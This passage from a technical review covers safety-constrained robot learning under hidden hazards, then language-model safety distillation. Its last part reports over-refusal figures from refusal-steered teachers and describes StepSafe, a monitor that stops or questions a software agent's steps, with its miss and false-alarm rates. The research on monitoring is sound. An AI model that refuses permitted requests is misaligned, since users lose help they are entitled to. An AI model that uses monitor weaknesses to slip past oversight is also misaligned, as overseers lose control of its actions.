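These measurements have a price. Messikommer and colleagues designed their method so that most training steps need no camera images, but a student that drives needs one at every step. The program also has to charge for collisions separately from reward, which the seven studies don't do:

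| Study | How hazards enter training | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Rules in the teacher | Driving score, infractions |
| Messikommer and colleagues | Reward | Success |
| Mammadov and colleagues | Reward | Success, return |
| Warrington and colleagues | Reward | Reward, collisions |
| Weihs and colleagues | Reward | Reward, success |
| Amiri and colleagues | Planner's constraints, student's reward | Success, crashes |
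| Zou and colleagues | Reward | Collision-free success, collisions |

Without a limit, the reward weights determine the collision rate. Zou and colleagues' policy collided in 8 to 34% of episodes with obstacles, depending on the task. A low rate can also mean that the robot is no longer attempting the task. When they removed the large model's proposed motion from training, the policy collided in 1.6% of episodes with moving obstacles in a cube-picking task, but it never completed the task.

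A formal limit helps only if it applies to harm. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats distillation as a constrained problem, but it limits the student's divergence from its teacher. At the fork, such a limit would forbid the detour, because the teacher never takes it. Mammadov and colleagues' tests suggest that this danger is real. They included a baseline called COSIL, which adjusts its imitation weight to hold the student at a set distance from the teacher. COSIL succeeded 28% of the time in Corners, 8% in CollectHealth and never in TunnelVision, where reinforcement learning without a teacher always succeeded.

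A policy with partial information can be trained under a limit on its own cost, as Zaccaria and colleagues do without a teacher. They compared constrained and unconstrained training on a small problem. With a history length of 1, the two policies earned almost the same reward, 1.885 and 1.889, but the constraint reduced the violation from 0.695 to 0.541. With a history length of 0, it reduced the violation from 1.158 to 0.682. The constrained policies still exceeded the limit after 10,000 iterations, so a policy trained under an explicit cost limit also needs to be checked after training.

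## What keeps the policy within its cost limit after deployment?

No part of the training program keeps the policy within its cost limit after deployment. Once the policy runs on a real robot, the simulator no longer computes costs from the true state, the critic no longer corrects the policy, and the multiplier no longer rises when collisions become too frequent. The deployed policy is a fixed rule that turns histories into action probabilities, and it is only as cautious as the simulator's hazards and sensors required. Engineers therefore have to build in a margin before deployment or add a safeguard that still works afterwards.

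### The fork after deployment

Suppose the real inspection gives the wrong lane 10% of the time, although the simulated one was always right. The policy trained to the limit of 0.1 inspects in 80% of episodes and guesses in the other 20%, so its real cost is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

A policy that always inspects has a real cost of 0.1, which just meets the limit. Training rejected it because it earned 0.2 less reward in simulation.

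If the inspection errs with probability e, the trained policy's cost is 0.1 + 0.8e, so any nonzero e puts it over the limit. Other tasks have the same problem, because the best policy in a simulator uses the whole limit whenever taking more risk increases reward. The violation doesn't show up in the reward either, since both lanes earn 10 and the real robot still averages 9.2. Nothing updates the multiplier after deployment. If it followed real costs, it would correct the policy by rising from 2 to 2.5, the value above which guessing with the worse sensor is no longer worthwhile.

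### How far a small simulator error can move the cost

A standard bound limits the harm that simulator errors can cause. It assumes that the same fixed policy runs in the simulator and in the real world, from the same distribution of starting situations. Let δ be the largest error, over all true states and actions, in the simulator's joint prediction of the next state and observation. The error is measured in total variation, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and in the real world.

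While the two runs have matched so far, the policy has the same history in both and can take the same action. One can then pair the runs so that they also match at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. By step t, they have separated with probability at most tδ. Before they separate their costs are equal, and afterwards the costs differ by at most c per step, where c is the largest one-step cost. The change in expected discounted cost is therefore at most

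Σₜ γᵗ · tδ · c = γδc/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and c = 1, the bound allows the discounted cost to change by up to 9.9. The largest possible discounted cost is 100, so the bound rules out most disasters, but it guarantees little when the limit is 1 or 2. Reducing it to 0.1 would require δ to be about 0.00001.

The prediction has to include the observation because the policy acts on it. At the fork, the simulator may predict every movement perfectly and still be wrong about the inspection. That error adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the cost, which equals the probability that the two runs separate. On long tasks, the added cost is usually below the bound, because the bound assumes that one mismatch can lead to the maximum cost at every later step.

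*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a bound of the same form for fully observed states, but adds a term cε₀/(1 − γ) for an error ε₀ in the starting situations. This term covers hazards whose positions differ from those in simulation. At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in where hazards start adds 1 to the bound.

Total variation penalises even small simulator errors heavily. If a deterministic simulator puts a robot's foot one millimetre from its real position, the predicted and real states never coincide and δ is 1. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a distance that grows with the size of the error. It bounds the real cost by the simulated cost plus γL/(1 − γ) times the average distance between predicted and real next states, where L is the maximum rate at which expected future cost changes with the state. Small errors therefore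 add little to the bound in open space, but L can be very large near the edge of a hazard.

### A tighter limit during training

The simplest margin is a lower cost limit in simulation than in reality. If the policy at the fork trains with a limit of d′, it guesses in a fraction 2d′ of episodes, and its real cost with 10% inspection errors is 0.1 + 0.8d′. Only d′ = 0 brings this within the real limit. If the inspection were wrong 15% of the time, no training limit would be low enough, because even at d′ = 0 the policy would always inspect. Inspecting carries no risk in the simulator and earns more reward than the detour.

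As and colleagues tested lower training limits with a real remote-controlled race car. Its cost includes collisions, weighted by the car's energy, and leaving the arena. When they lowered the training limit to 7.5 and then to 0, the real cost fell but stayed over the original limit. At 0, the training algorithm didn't find a policy that met the training limit even in simulation. They add that a uniform margin is poorly targeted because it restricts the car as much where the simulator is accurate as where it is not.

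Engineers can also enlarge the obstacles during training to allow for differences in dynamics after deployment. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) suggests this for a drone policy that went deeper into obstacles when it moved from its training simulator to one with more realistic dynamics. Over 100 flights, its average deepest incursion grew from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres.

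Another way to get a margin is to limit the average cost over the worst outcomes instead of over all outcomes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this and tests the policy on a wheeled robot. The policy was safe in 99.1% of simulated trials and 99.2% of 500 real ones, while its success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. This is a good result for handling sensor noise and slow motors, but the laboratory had the same layout as the simulator, so the robot met no hazard that its training had left out.

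A margin of this kind can't detect a hazard, and it adds no caution about one that the simulator doesn't count. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a study of a robot that moves people between a bed and a wheelchair, the simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so policies learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped the real chair. A collision limit of zero would not have helped if tipping never counted as a cost. The researchers had to notice the problem themselves, and then enlarged the simulated wheelchair's collision shape, which stopped the real robot from touching the chair.

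### Randomized and pessimistic simulation

Domain randomization varies the simulator's physical properties, such as friction or motor strength, between episodes. The policy then has to work across a range of simulated robots that ideally includes one close to the real robot. But the cost limit usually applies to the average cost over that range, so the policy may still exceed it on the real robot.

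The fork shows the difference this makes. In every row below, the real inspection errs 10% of the time:

| Inspection errors in training | Training limit | Reward in training | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.18 |
| None | 0.05 | 9.1 | 0.14 |
| None | 0 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10% | 0.1 | 9.11 | 0.144 |
| Always 10% | 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Always 20% | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.05 |

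The fourth policy was trained on a range of error rates that includes the real robot's, but it still breaks the limit because the average error rate in simulation was only 5%. Assuming the highest error rate in the range keeps the policy within the limit. Assuming twice that rate is also safe, but the policy then takes the detour in half of the episodes and earns 1.5 less reward.

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, is a cheap way to be pessimistic. At each training step, several simulators with different physical properties predict the next state from the same state and action. The program adds up the variance of their predictions over the components of the state, and charges the cost

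c(s, a) + w · variance(s, a),

where w is a weight the engineer chooses. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, such as a car at the edge of a skid. Everything else in training stays the same. With at least eight simulators, the method met its limits on all three of the simulated tasks used to test this number, and training took only slightly longer.

As and colleagues trained policies for a race car and for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The Go1's cost was the number of steps with a joint in the outer quarter of its range. Plain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots, while SPiDR met it on both. The Go1 walked about as well with either method, and the race car earned more reward with SPiDR because it no longer overshot its target. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the throttle range from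 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make plain randomization safe.

The method's guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. As and colleagues prove that a policy within the penalized limit is safe in reality if the penalty at least matches the effect of the worst simulator error. Nobody can check that condition from simulation alone. They advise starting with a high w and lowering it over real trials until the measured cost is near the limit. Tangri and Calliess, who used SPiDR as a baseline, also had to tune its penalty for each environment.

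SPiDR can also serve as a privileged cost signal. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a policy to swing up a pole on a cart from three small greyscale images, while the penalty used the true positions and velocities. The policy stayed within its cost limit when the dynamics changed. However, the images showed both the cart and the pole, so the policy could infer most of what the penalty depended on. Little was hidden from the policies on real robots either, since motion capture tracked the car among obstacles that never moved, and the Go1 measures its own joint angles.

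A hazard that every simulator omits causes no disagreement between their predictions, so the penalty there is zero. For example, if the wheelchairs are bolted down in every simulator, every simulator predicts that pushing is fine. The penalty would also miss the faulty inspection at the fork, since simulators with different inspection errors still predict the same positions. Randomizing hazard locations helps with the kinds of hazard that engineers think to include, and so does hand-written caution like that of LEAD's modified driving teacher. Both methods make the policy careful without giving it the hazard's location.

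### Critics and shields that run on the robot

A cost critic can veto dangerous actions on the deployed robot only if it was trained on inputs the robot will have. This rules out a privileged critic, however accurate. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on privileged simulator data to predict future unsafe events. The tenth of states with the highest predicted danger led to a collision within two seconds 6.88 times as often as the average state. The team used the critic to choose which conditions the robot should practise, then discarded it.

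Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained several networks to predict whether a walking robot will get through the next half second without a failure such as a fall. A shield compares a pessimistic combination of their predictions with a safety threshold. If the policy's action u₀ would violate the resulting condition aᵀu ≥ b, the shield replaces it with

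u = u₀ + (b − aᵀu₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/k) · a.

Here, a is the direction in which changing the action raises predicted safety fastest, σ measures how much the networks disagree, and k is a constant. The correction gets smaller as the disagreement grows. The pessimistic combination partly compensates, because disagreement also lowers the predicted safety and so triggers the shield earlier.

In simulated tests with noisy actions, pushes and uneven ground, the shielded policy succeeded more often than an ordinary policy or one whose shield looked less far ahead. Looking ahead one second instead of half a second made the shield overcautious and tended to lower performance under strong disturbances. Ju and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real robot or with hazards that the sensors miss.

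At the fork, a shield could forbid any lane with a predicted cost above 0.1 and make the robot inspect instead. Before inspection, a critic with the robot's own inputs gives each lane a cost of 0.5, so the shield blocks every guess. This lowers the real cost from 0.18 to 0.1. The shield applies the limit at every history, which is the stricter rule that Ho and colleagues proposed. But it can't detect an unreliable inspection. Its cost estimates come from the simulator, where the risk after an inspection is zero, so it would let the robot proceed even if half of the readings were wrong.

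The same applies to any hazard the sensors don't detect. The shield may slow the robot down at every blind corner, but it can't identify the corner where someone is standing.

### Limits enforced from estimated friction and contact

Some limits apply to quantities that the robot can measure or estimate directly, so a controller can enforce them regardless of the policy's output. Bjelonic and colleagues do this for joint angles. As a joint moves through a band near its mechanical stop, their controller moves any target beyond the stop back towards the stop, until the position error no longer produces torque that pushes the joint further that way. The same rule runs in the simulator and on the robot, so the policy learns with the safeguard in place.

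*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to slipping. A six-legged robot's policy proposes joint positions, and an optimizer running 500 times a second finds torques that follow the proposal within a set of constraints. A separate network estimates the ground's friction, the body's velocity and which feet are touching the ground. It is trained to match the simulator's true values but takes only recent sensor readings as input, so the robot can still make these estimates after deployment.

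They counted foot slips of more than 4 centimetres, excessive torques and joint collisions over twenty simulated trials on slopes and stairs:

| Controller | Slips | Joint collisions | Excess torques | Climbed the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained end to end, no constraints | 5 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Policy that adapts to its history, no constraints | 2 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Hand-designed controller with constraints | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
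| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The constrained controller reached its target speed on a real oil-coated surface without joint collisions or excessive torques. The same policy without the constraints slipped badly about eight seconds into the test.

The optimizer ranks the friction constraint below following the policy's proposal, and torque limits above it. If the policy proposes a movement that can't avoid slipping, the optimizer follows it anyway. The constraint also depends on an estimate of the friction coefficient. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simulator to data from a simulated two-legged robot on slippery ground and got a coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. If the largest safe horizontal force is roughly friction times the vertical force, a controller that trusted this estimate would allow more than three times the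 safe force.

These constraints can respond to a hazard once it affects the robot's movement. Oil changes how a foot slides only after the foot steps on it, and an undetected open stairwell doesn't affect movement until the robot falls in.

### Adapting to real data

Real data can correct simulator errors nobody expected. Dai and colleagues trained a 19-kilogram two-legged robot under ordinary randomization, then either loaded it with 15 kilograms or put it on an oiled surface. For each condition, they collected about 30 minutes of real walking with 20 policies. They used the recordings to adjust a learned model of the robot's dynamics, then continued training the policy inside that model. The original policy failed all five real trials in each condition, while the adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on the oil.

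Widening the randomization to include both conditions didn't work nearly as well. In simulation, the resulting policy walked on its knees to stay stable, which Dai and colleagues counted as a failure in every case.

Adaptation has its own risks. When the recordings came from a single policy, they covered too few situations, and the learned model predicted steady walking for a policy that immediately collapsed in the full simulator. A cost predictor with the same fault would rate a policy as safe in situations its data didn't cover. Recording many policies fixed this in the experiments, but it means running less reliable policies on the real robot, some with added noise. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as the next step but set no separate cost limit.

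*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) does have one. Its method estimates a short code for the real robot's dynamics from real data, and its theorem bounds the deployed cost by

d + L · (expected error in the code),

where L is again how fast cost can change, this time with the code. The second term vanishes as the estimate becomes exact. Until then, the robot may exceed the limit, and engineers can calculate by how much only if they know both L and the error.

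None of this reveals a hazard that is absent from the recordings. At the fork, the robot's log shows the same inspection results and chosen lanes whether or not the lane was clear. If the robot has a bump sensor, the log also contains the collisions, and the program can learn that inspections fail 10% of the time. Without a bump sensor, someone has to record the collisions for the robot.

### Measuring violations without the simulator

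After deployment, engineers can't rely on the simulator to count collisions, so they need another way to measure them. In a laboratory, they can film the robot, track it with motion capture or put pressure sensors on the obstacles. They can also set up the hazard themselves, for example by placing a foam block in a known lane before each run. This gives them the true state, as the simulator did, without giving it to the robot. Tests of whether the policy has too much information about hazards, or fails to use the information it has, are easier to run in the simulator before release.

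The instruments used to test a policy must not also supply its inputs. The real quadrotor and the race car both used motion capture to estimate their positions. Those tests measure how well the policies handle real dynamics, but they provide little evidence about a robot that has to navigate with its own camera.

Ovinnikov and colleagues counted contacts on the real robot by hand from video. On a fixed staircase, the four-legged robot hit a lower leg in 33 of 50 trials with an ordinary policy and in none with a policy trained by their method. On a single 25-centimetre step, with 300 crossings per method, the robot's legs collided with the step in 10.7% of crossings with their method and 29.0% with a rival way of choosing training conditions. But the robot scuffed its feet about twice as often with their method, 29.0 times per 100 crossings compared with 14.3. Their safety cost didn't include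 foot contacts, so a log of that cost alone would have missed the increase. This is a good reason for observers to record more than the events that training penalized.

In everyday use, engineers mostly have incident records such as damage reports, repairs and complaints. To calculate an incident rate, they also need the total number of episodes. Minor incidents go unrecorded more often than serious ones. Staged tests or a sample of filmed episodes can show what fraction of incidents is recorded.

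If each episode independently has probability p of a violation, the chance that n episodes pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n, so 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. If one violation occurs, the total rises to about 4,700 episodes. If the records catch only half of all violations, the run without a recorded violation has to be twice as long.

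The same calculation shows how much the real tests can establish:

| Test | Violations or failures | Highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot on oil, Dai and colleagues | 0 of 5 | 45% |
| Drone flights, *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* | 0 of about 10 | 26% |
| Stair climbing, Ovinnikov and colleagues | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
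| Wheeled robot, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* | 4 of 500 | 1.8% |

These figures apply only to conditions like those of the test. The stair result tells us nothing about a different staircase.

A limit of 0.1 is much easier to check. Counting violations is a better test than requiring a clean run, because a policy exactly at the limit has only a 4% chance of 30 clean episodes. Over 100 observed episodes at the fork, an acceptable policy would have 16 or more collisions only about 4% of the time, while the policy with a real cost of 0.18 would have that many about 75% of the time.

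Every change to the policy restarts the count, so frequent updates require a lot of checking. Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, estimates a new policy's cost from episodes recorded under the old one. It multiplies each recorded cost by the probability that the new policy would have taken the same actions, divided by the old policy's probability of taking them. This works even when the policies act on histories, because the unknown probabilities of states and observations cancel.

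At the fork, the old policy inspects in 80% of episodes, and in 8% of all episodes it inspects and then has an accident. To estimate the accident rate of a new policy that always inspects, we weight each of those accidents by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each accident after a guess by zero. This gives the correct estimate, 0.08 × 1.25 = 0.1, without running the new policy.

Dejavu deploys a new policy only when an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. It divides a fixed error allowance among all future tests to keep the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy below a chosen level (10% in the experiments). Tangri and Calliess tested it on three simulated tasks that stood in for the real world, with deliberately optimistic simulators for training and 20 runs each. It stayed within its error allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that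 learned directly in the "real" environment earned even more reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

The guarantee requires a safe starting policy, a record of true costs, and conditions that don't change over time. The policy being tested must also have a true cost some way below the limit, because the test takes more episodes as the gap shrinks. The policy that always inspects has a cost of exactly 0.1, so it would almost never pass. The more pessimistic policy takes the detour half the time and has a true cost of 0.05, which is low enough to pass. But the old policy never takes the detour, so its records contain no evidence about what happens there.

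## Do language models taught with privileged safety information fail in the same way?

They can, but most published safety methods avoid the conditions that cause the failure. A language model that copies a better-informed teacher learns the average of what the teacher does, just as a robot does. In most safety work, though, the teacher's extra information is an instruction to be careful or an interpretation of text and images that the student also receives. These methods more often fail because the teacher is wrong about the risk, cannot correct an answer that is already going wrong, or teaches mostly style.

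### One model as teacher and student

The method behind this work is on-policy self-distillation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, describe the basic loop:

1. The student receives a prompt x and writes an answer y.
2. A frozen copy of the same model receives x and some privileged information c, such as a worked solution. The copy writes nothing. At each position in the student's answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
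3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

The loss is

E[ (1/|y|) Σₙ KL( p_T(· | x, c, y_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<n) ) ],

where |y| is the length of the answer and y_<n is the part before position n. The teacher p_T and the student p_S start with the same weights. Each token is an action, and the prompt plus the answer so far is the student's history. The student acts and the teacher labels, as in DAgger, but this teacher is only better informed than the student, not more capable. The privileged information can be a solution, a verdict that the request is harmful, or a description of what the user wants. The deployed model gets none of it.

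### A perfect teacher with nothing to teach

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that this loss splits into two parts:

E[KL(teacher ‖ student)] = I(token; c | history) + E[KL(average teacher ‖ student)].

The first part is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the privileged information, given the history. No student can reduce it, so training can shrink only the second part. The best student therefore matches the teacher's average, which is the result behind the imitation gap in robots. At the fork, a student that already guesses each lane half the time has a first part of ln 2 and a second part of 0. It still differs from the teacher by ln 2, and further training on the teacher cannot reduce that difference.

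In their counterexample, the task is to write T binary digits, and an answer is correct if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher receives the student's finished answer as privileged information and copies its last digit to every position, so it always succeeds when it writes an answer itself. But at each position the student has not yet written its last digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaged over the student's possible answers, the teacher therefore gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, as the student does, so training changes nothing.

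The student could succeed every time without the missing digit by writing any first digit and then repeating it. As with the inspection at the fork, a good policy exists that uses only the information the student has, but the teacher's labels never indicate it.

When does such a teacher help? Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, derive a necessary and sufficient condition for the distillation update to point in the same direction as the student's own reward gradient. One teacher that meets it is

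teacher(a | s, c) ∝ student(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β),

where s is the student's history, β is a positive constant, and A is how much better than usual the student would do if it chose token a and then continued alone. Knowing c must not change which tokens this teacher favours. In practice they train the teacher on its own rewards, with a penalty for departing from the student, much as Messikommer and colleagues did with robots. The guarantee doesn't cover this practical version.

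Feng and colleagues also keep their teacher close to the student. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with three runs per method. Ordinary self-distillation averaged 42.8% across three competition benchmarks. Showing the teacher the student's finished answer raised this to only 43.4%, and training the teacher without that answer gave 42.9%. Combining the two gave 48.4%, so the answer helped much only when the teacher also learned to use it in a way the student could follow.

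### A teacher that has read the whole solution

The counterexample is artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, measured a related mismatch on real mathematics problems. Zhang sampled a student's answers to 1,000 problems and rescored them with two teachers, one given the full solution and the other only the first half. Zhang compared the models' 16 most likely tokens and measured how much probability the teachers gave to tokens that were unlikely under the student. Both kinds of mismatch rose near the end of the answer and were larger when the solution was longer.

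A second test used 5,000 problems, with four attempts at each. The full-view teacher got at least one attempt right on 90.18% of problems when the solution was shorter than 128 tokens, but on 9.09% when it was 768 to 1,024 tokens. In the longer groups, the half-view teacher sometimes did better, by up to 9.1 points. Length itself may not be the cause, since long solutions tend to belong to hard problems, but a teacher that fails this often when shown the full solution is still a poor guide.

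Some students trained on the full view also referred to a "reference solution" that nobody had shown them. Zhang counted 23 such shortcuts at the end of training. A blended target, which starts from the half-view teacher and adds only part of the full view's effect, reduced the count to 18.

The student still improved despite the mismatch. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the untrained model scored 58.2, full-view distillation 67.9 and the blended target 70.3. The mismatch would do more harm at the fork, because the student cannot work out which lane has the hazard, whereas a mathematics problem contains enough information to determine its answer and the student lacks only the working.

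### Can the student reconstruct it?

Robert and Qader conclude from results like these and from the robotics literature that, as a general rule, privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. They consider the final answer the riskiest thing to show a teacher, followed by the worked solution, and plans, hints and comments on specific errors safer. In one comparison they cite, a weaker model taught by a stronger one scored 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints.

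Their explanation is that a teacher that is given the answer doesn't need to write "wait" or "maybe", or to go back and check, so it gives these words low probability and the student stops using them. But the student needs them to search for the answer. This problem closely parallels the one at the fork, where the robot teacher never inspects, and it may account for the losses of up to 17% that the review reports for reasoning models.

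The rule seems right for hidden facts but is imprecise for mathematics, where the student could always work out the final answer in principle. The rule should instead depend on whether the student can work it out by the time it writes the token in question. Robert and Qader call their ranking only partially supported. For instance, the final answer seems neither to help nor to harm when a model teaches itself. They also cover only mathematics, mostly in small models from one family.

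### Instructions to refuse

In safety training, the teacher's extra information is often much less specific than a solution. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds one text to the teacher's prompt to steer the teacher towards refusal when the request is harmful, and another to keep it helpful when the request is harmless. The added text reveals whether the request is harmful. The student doesn't get this label, but in clear cases it can work it out from the request. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives its teacher a written safety policy. If the policy is the same for every request, it contains no facts about any particular request, and the student can store it in its weights.

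Fu and colleagues acknowledge that safety has no privileged signal that can serve as ground truth, so they choose the teacher's text by how often it turns an unsafe response from the frozen model into a safe one. The texts they trained with did this for 9% to 78% of harmful requests. A higher rate always led to a less harmful student, but they trained with only three texts on each of three models.

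A teacher can refuse reliably at the start of an answer and still fail later. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had the student begin answering a harmful request before the teacher took over. The longer the student's unsafe beginning, the less often the teacher brought the answer back to safety. A robot teacher that sees the hazard can at least show the student how to back out of it, but the teacher in *EOPSA* has the same weights as the student and presumably the same tendency to continue the text already written.

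Liu and colleagues also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student. Of those tokens, 71% were unrelated to safety and mostly reflected differences in phrasing caused by the longer prompt. Stopping answers before the teacher became unreliable, and training only on safety-related tokens, halved the amount of text the student had to generate. The method trained on about 2% of tokens and gave better safety and reasoning than training on all of them.

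Students don't always learn a teacher's excessive caution. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student trained on it did not over-refuse.

### When the user's intent is hidden

The user's true intent would be a better match for the hazard at the fork. Suppose people send exactly the same question about locks, and one in ten of them is a burglar. A teacher that is given each person's intent refuses the burglars and helps everyone else. The student that best copies this teacher under the usual loss refuses one request in ten at random, so it helps 90% of the burglars and refuses 10% of the honest users. The teacher also never asks what the information is for, so the student doesn't learn to ask.

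PolicyAlign reverses the direction of the divergence, which would not help here. Suppose the teacher asks a question 1% of the time and gives the wrong response once in a million. If we treat each response as a single choice, the best copy of the teacher under the reversed loss helps about 96% of the time, whoever the user is.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) do give their teacher a description of intent, but that description is an annotator's interpretation. They study requests in which the image and the text look harmless separately and are risky only in combination. In one example, a user wants encouragement to change their hair with "this tool", and the image shows a lit cigarette. The student receives the image and the request.

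Their first test involved no training. They gave a frozen model intent annotations from an earlier dataset and compared its responses on 300 inputs. The share of responses with a refusal in the first sentence rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that were both fully safe and reasonably helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. Some of the annotations contained motives that neither the image nor the text supported, and others gave the worst interpretation of an ambiguous request.

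Deng and colleagues then wrote new annotations from the image and text alone. These list the visible evidence, remaining uncertainties and plausible harmless readings, but omit safety labels and instructions to refuse. With these annotations, the refusal rate was 12.1% and the joint success rate was 41.7%.

The trained students followed the same pattern. The table shows the percentage of responses that were both safe and helpful, as judged by another language model:

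| Test set | Untrained | No annotation | Earlier annotations | New annotations, shuffled | New annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO and HoliSafe | 43.9 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 53.5 |
| BeaverTails-V | 31.0 | 39.3 | 35.5 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| MSSBench | 39.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 39.0 |
| MOSSBench | 29.3 | 30.0 | 12.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 30.3 | 26.1 | 13.3 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look risky, the student trained on the earlier annotations scored almost 17 points below the untrained model. Shuffling the new annotations between inputs removed most of their benefit, so the student trained on them wasn't just learning to sound careful. The joint score doesn't separate missed risks from needless refusals, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

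The student could infer the new annotations, because they contain nothing that isn't in its own input. The exception is an invented motive, which no one could infer. In that case the teacher is wrong about the risk and the student becomes too cautious, whereas at the fork the teacher is right about the hazard and the student takes too many risks.

### A monitor that judges each step

Missed risks are easier to see in *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper trains a monitor that reads the record of a software agent's work and decides, before each action, whether to let it continue, ask for clarification or stop it. A labelling model reads each complete record and marks the first sign of risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which stopping would prevent the harm.

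Such labels could easily contain hindsight. To prevent this, a second model receives only what the monitor would have seen by that step and rejects any label that this evidence doesn't support. The training data also include 512 pairs of records that are identical until the violation. Every shared step has the same target, "continue", so the monitor can't learn from these labels to react to something it hasn't yet seen. This is similar to moving the hidden hazard and checking that the robot's action stays the same.

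The monitor learns first from examples, then from rewards that depend on the stage. Asking earns the most after the first sign of risk, and only stopping earns a reward at the last step where the violation can still be prevented. Training also includes self-distillation, with a small weight. On unsafe steps, the teacher receives the correct verdict and a description of the violation. On safe steps, it receives the verdict that continuing is correct, along with rules drawn from the monitor's own false alarms. Gu and colleagues keep a rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms they test it on and none of the matched real violations.

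They tested the monitors on five benchmarks with 4,033 records in total. The last column covers 327 pairs of safe and unsafe records of the same task:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter monitor | Unsafe records missed | Safe records interrupted | Both records in a pair judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Examples | 35.4% | 18.2% | 70.9% |
| Examples and stage rewards | 27.2% | 20.9% | 68.2% |
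| All of these and the privileged teacher | 27.6% | 20.0% | 75.5% |

The stage rewards account for the drop in missed violations, and the privileged teacher didn't reduce them further. The teacher's effect on false alarms is about the size of the variation between training runs, but the improvement on pairs is clearer. When the teacher saw only descriptions of violations, interruptions of safe records rose to 22.9%, and the rules from false alarms brought that rate back down. A larger version of the monitor missed fewer violations (21.7%) but interrupted 25.2% of safe records.

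The monitor can usually infer the privileged fact, since the second model has checked that it can. The point where the risk starts is less certain, and Gu and colleagues call it subjective. StepSafe also handles missing information better than plain copying does, because both its rewards and its labels include asking. For example, a monitor that can't determine whether a recipient may see a file can be rewarded for asking.

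### No cost limit and no simulator

None of these safety studies directly tests a teacher with truly hidden facts, whose student should fail as the robot does.

They also have no explicit cost limit. Fu, Deng, Gu and their colleagues all fix the balance between safety and helpfulness by choosing data, labels and loss weights. If an operator allowed StepSafe to miss 10% of unsafe records, no multiplier would rise when it missed 27.6%. As with robots, a multiplier would have to depend on the violations the student commits without the privileged prompt.

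Those violations are harder to measure than collisions in a simulator. Deng and colleagues use a language model to judge safety. Gu and colleagues use one to mark the last preventable step, though its marks agree well with the benchmarks' own labels. Errors in such judgements would lead to errors in a multiplier based on them, as would collisions missed by a camera.
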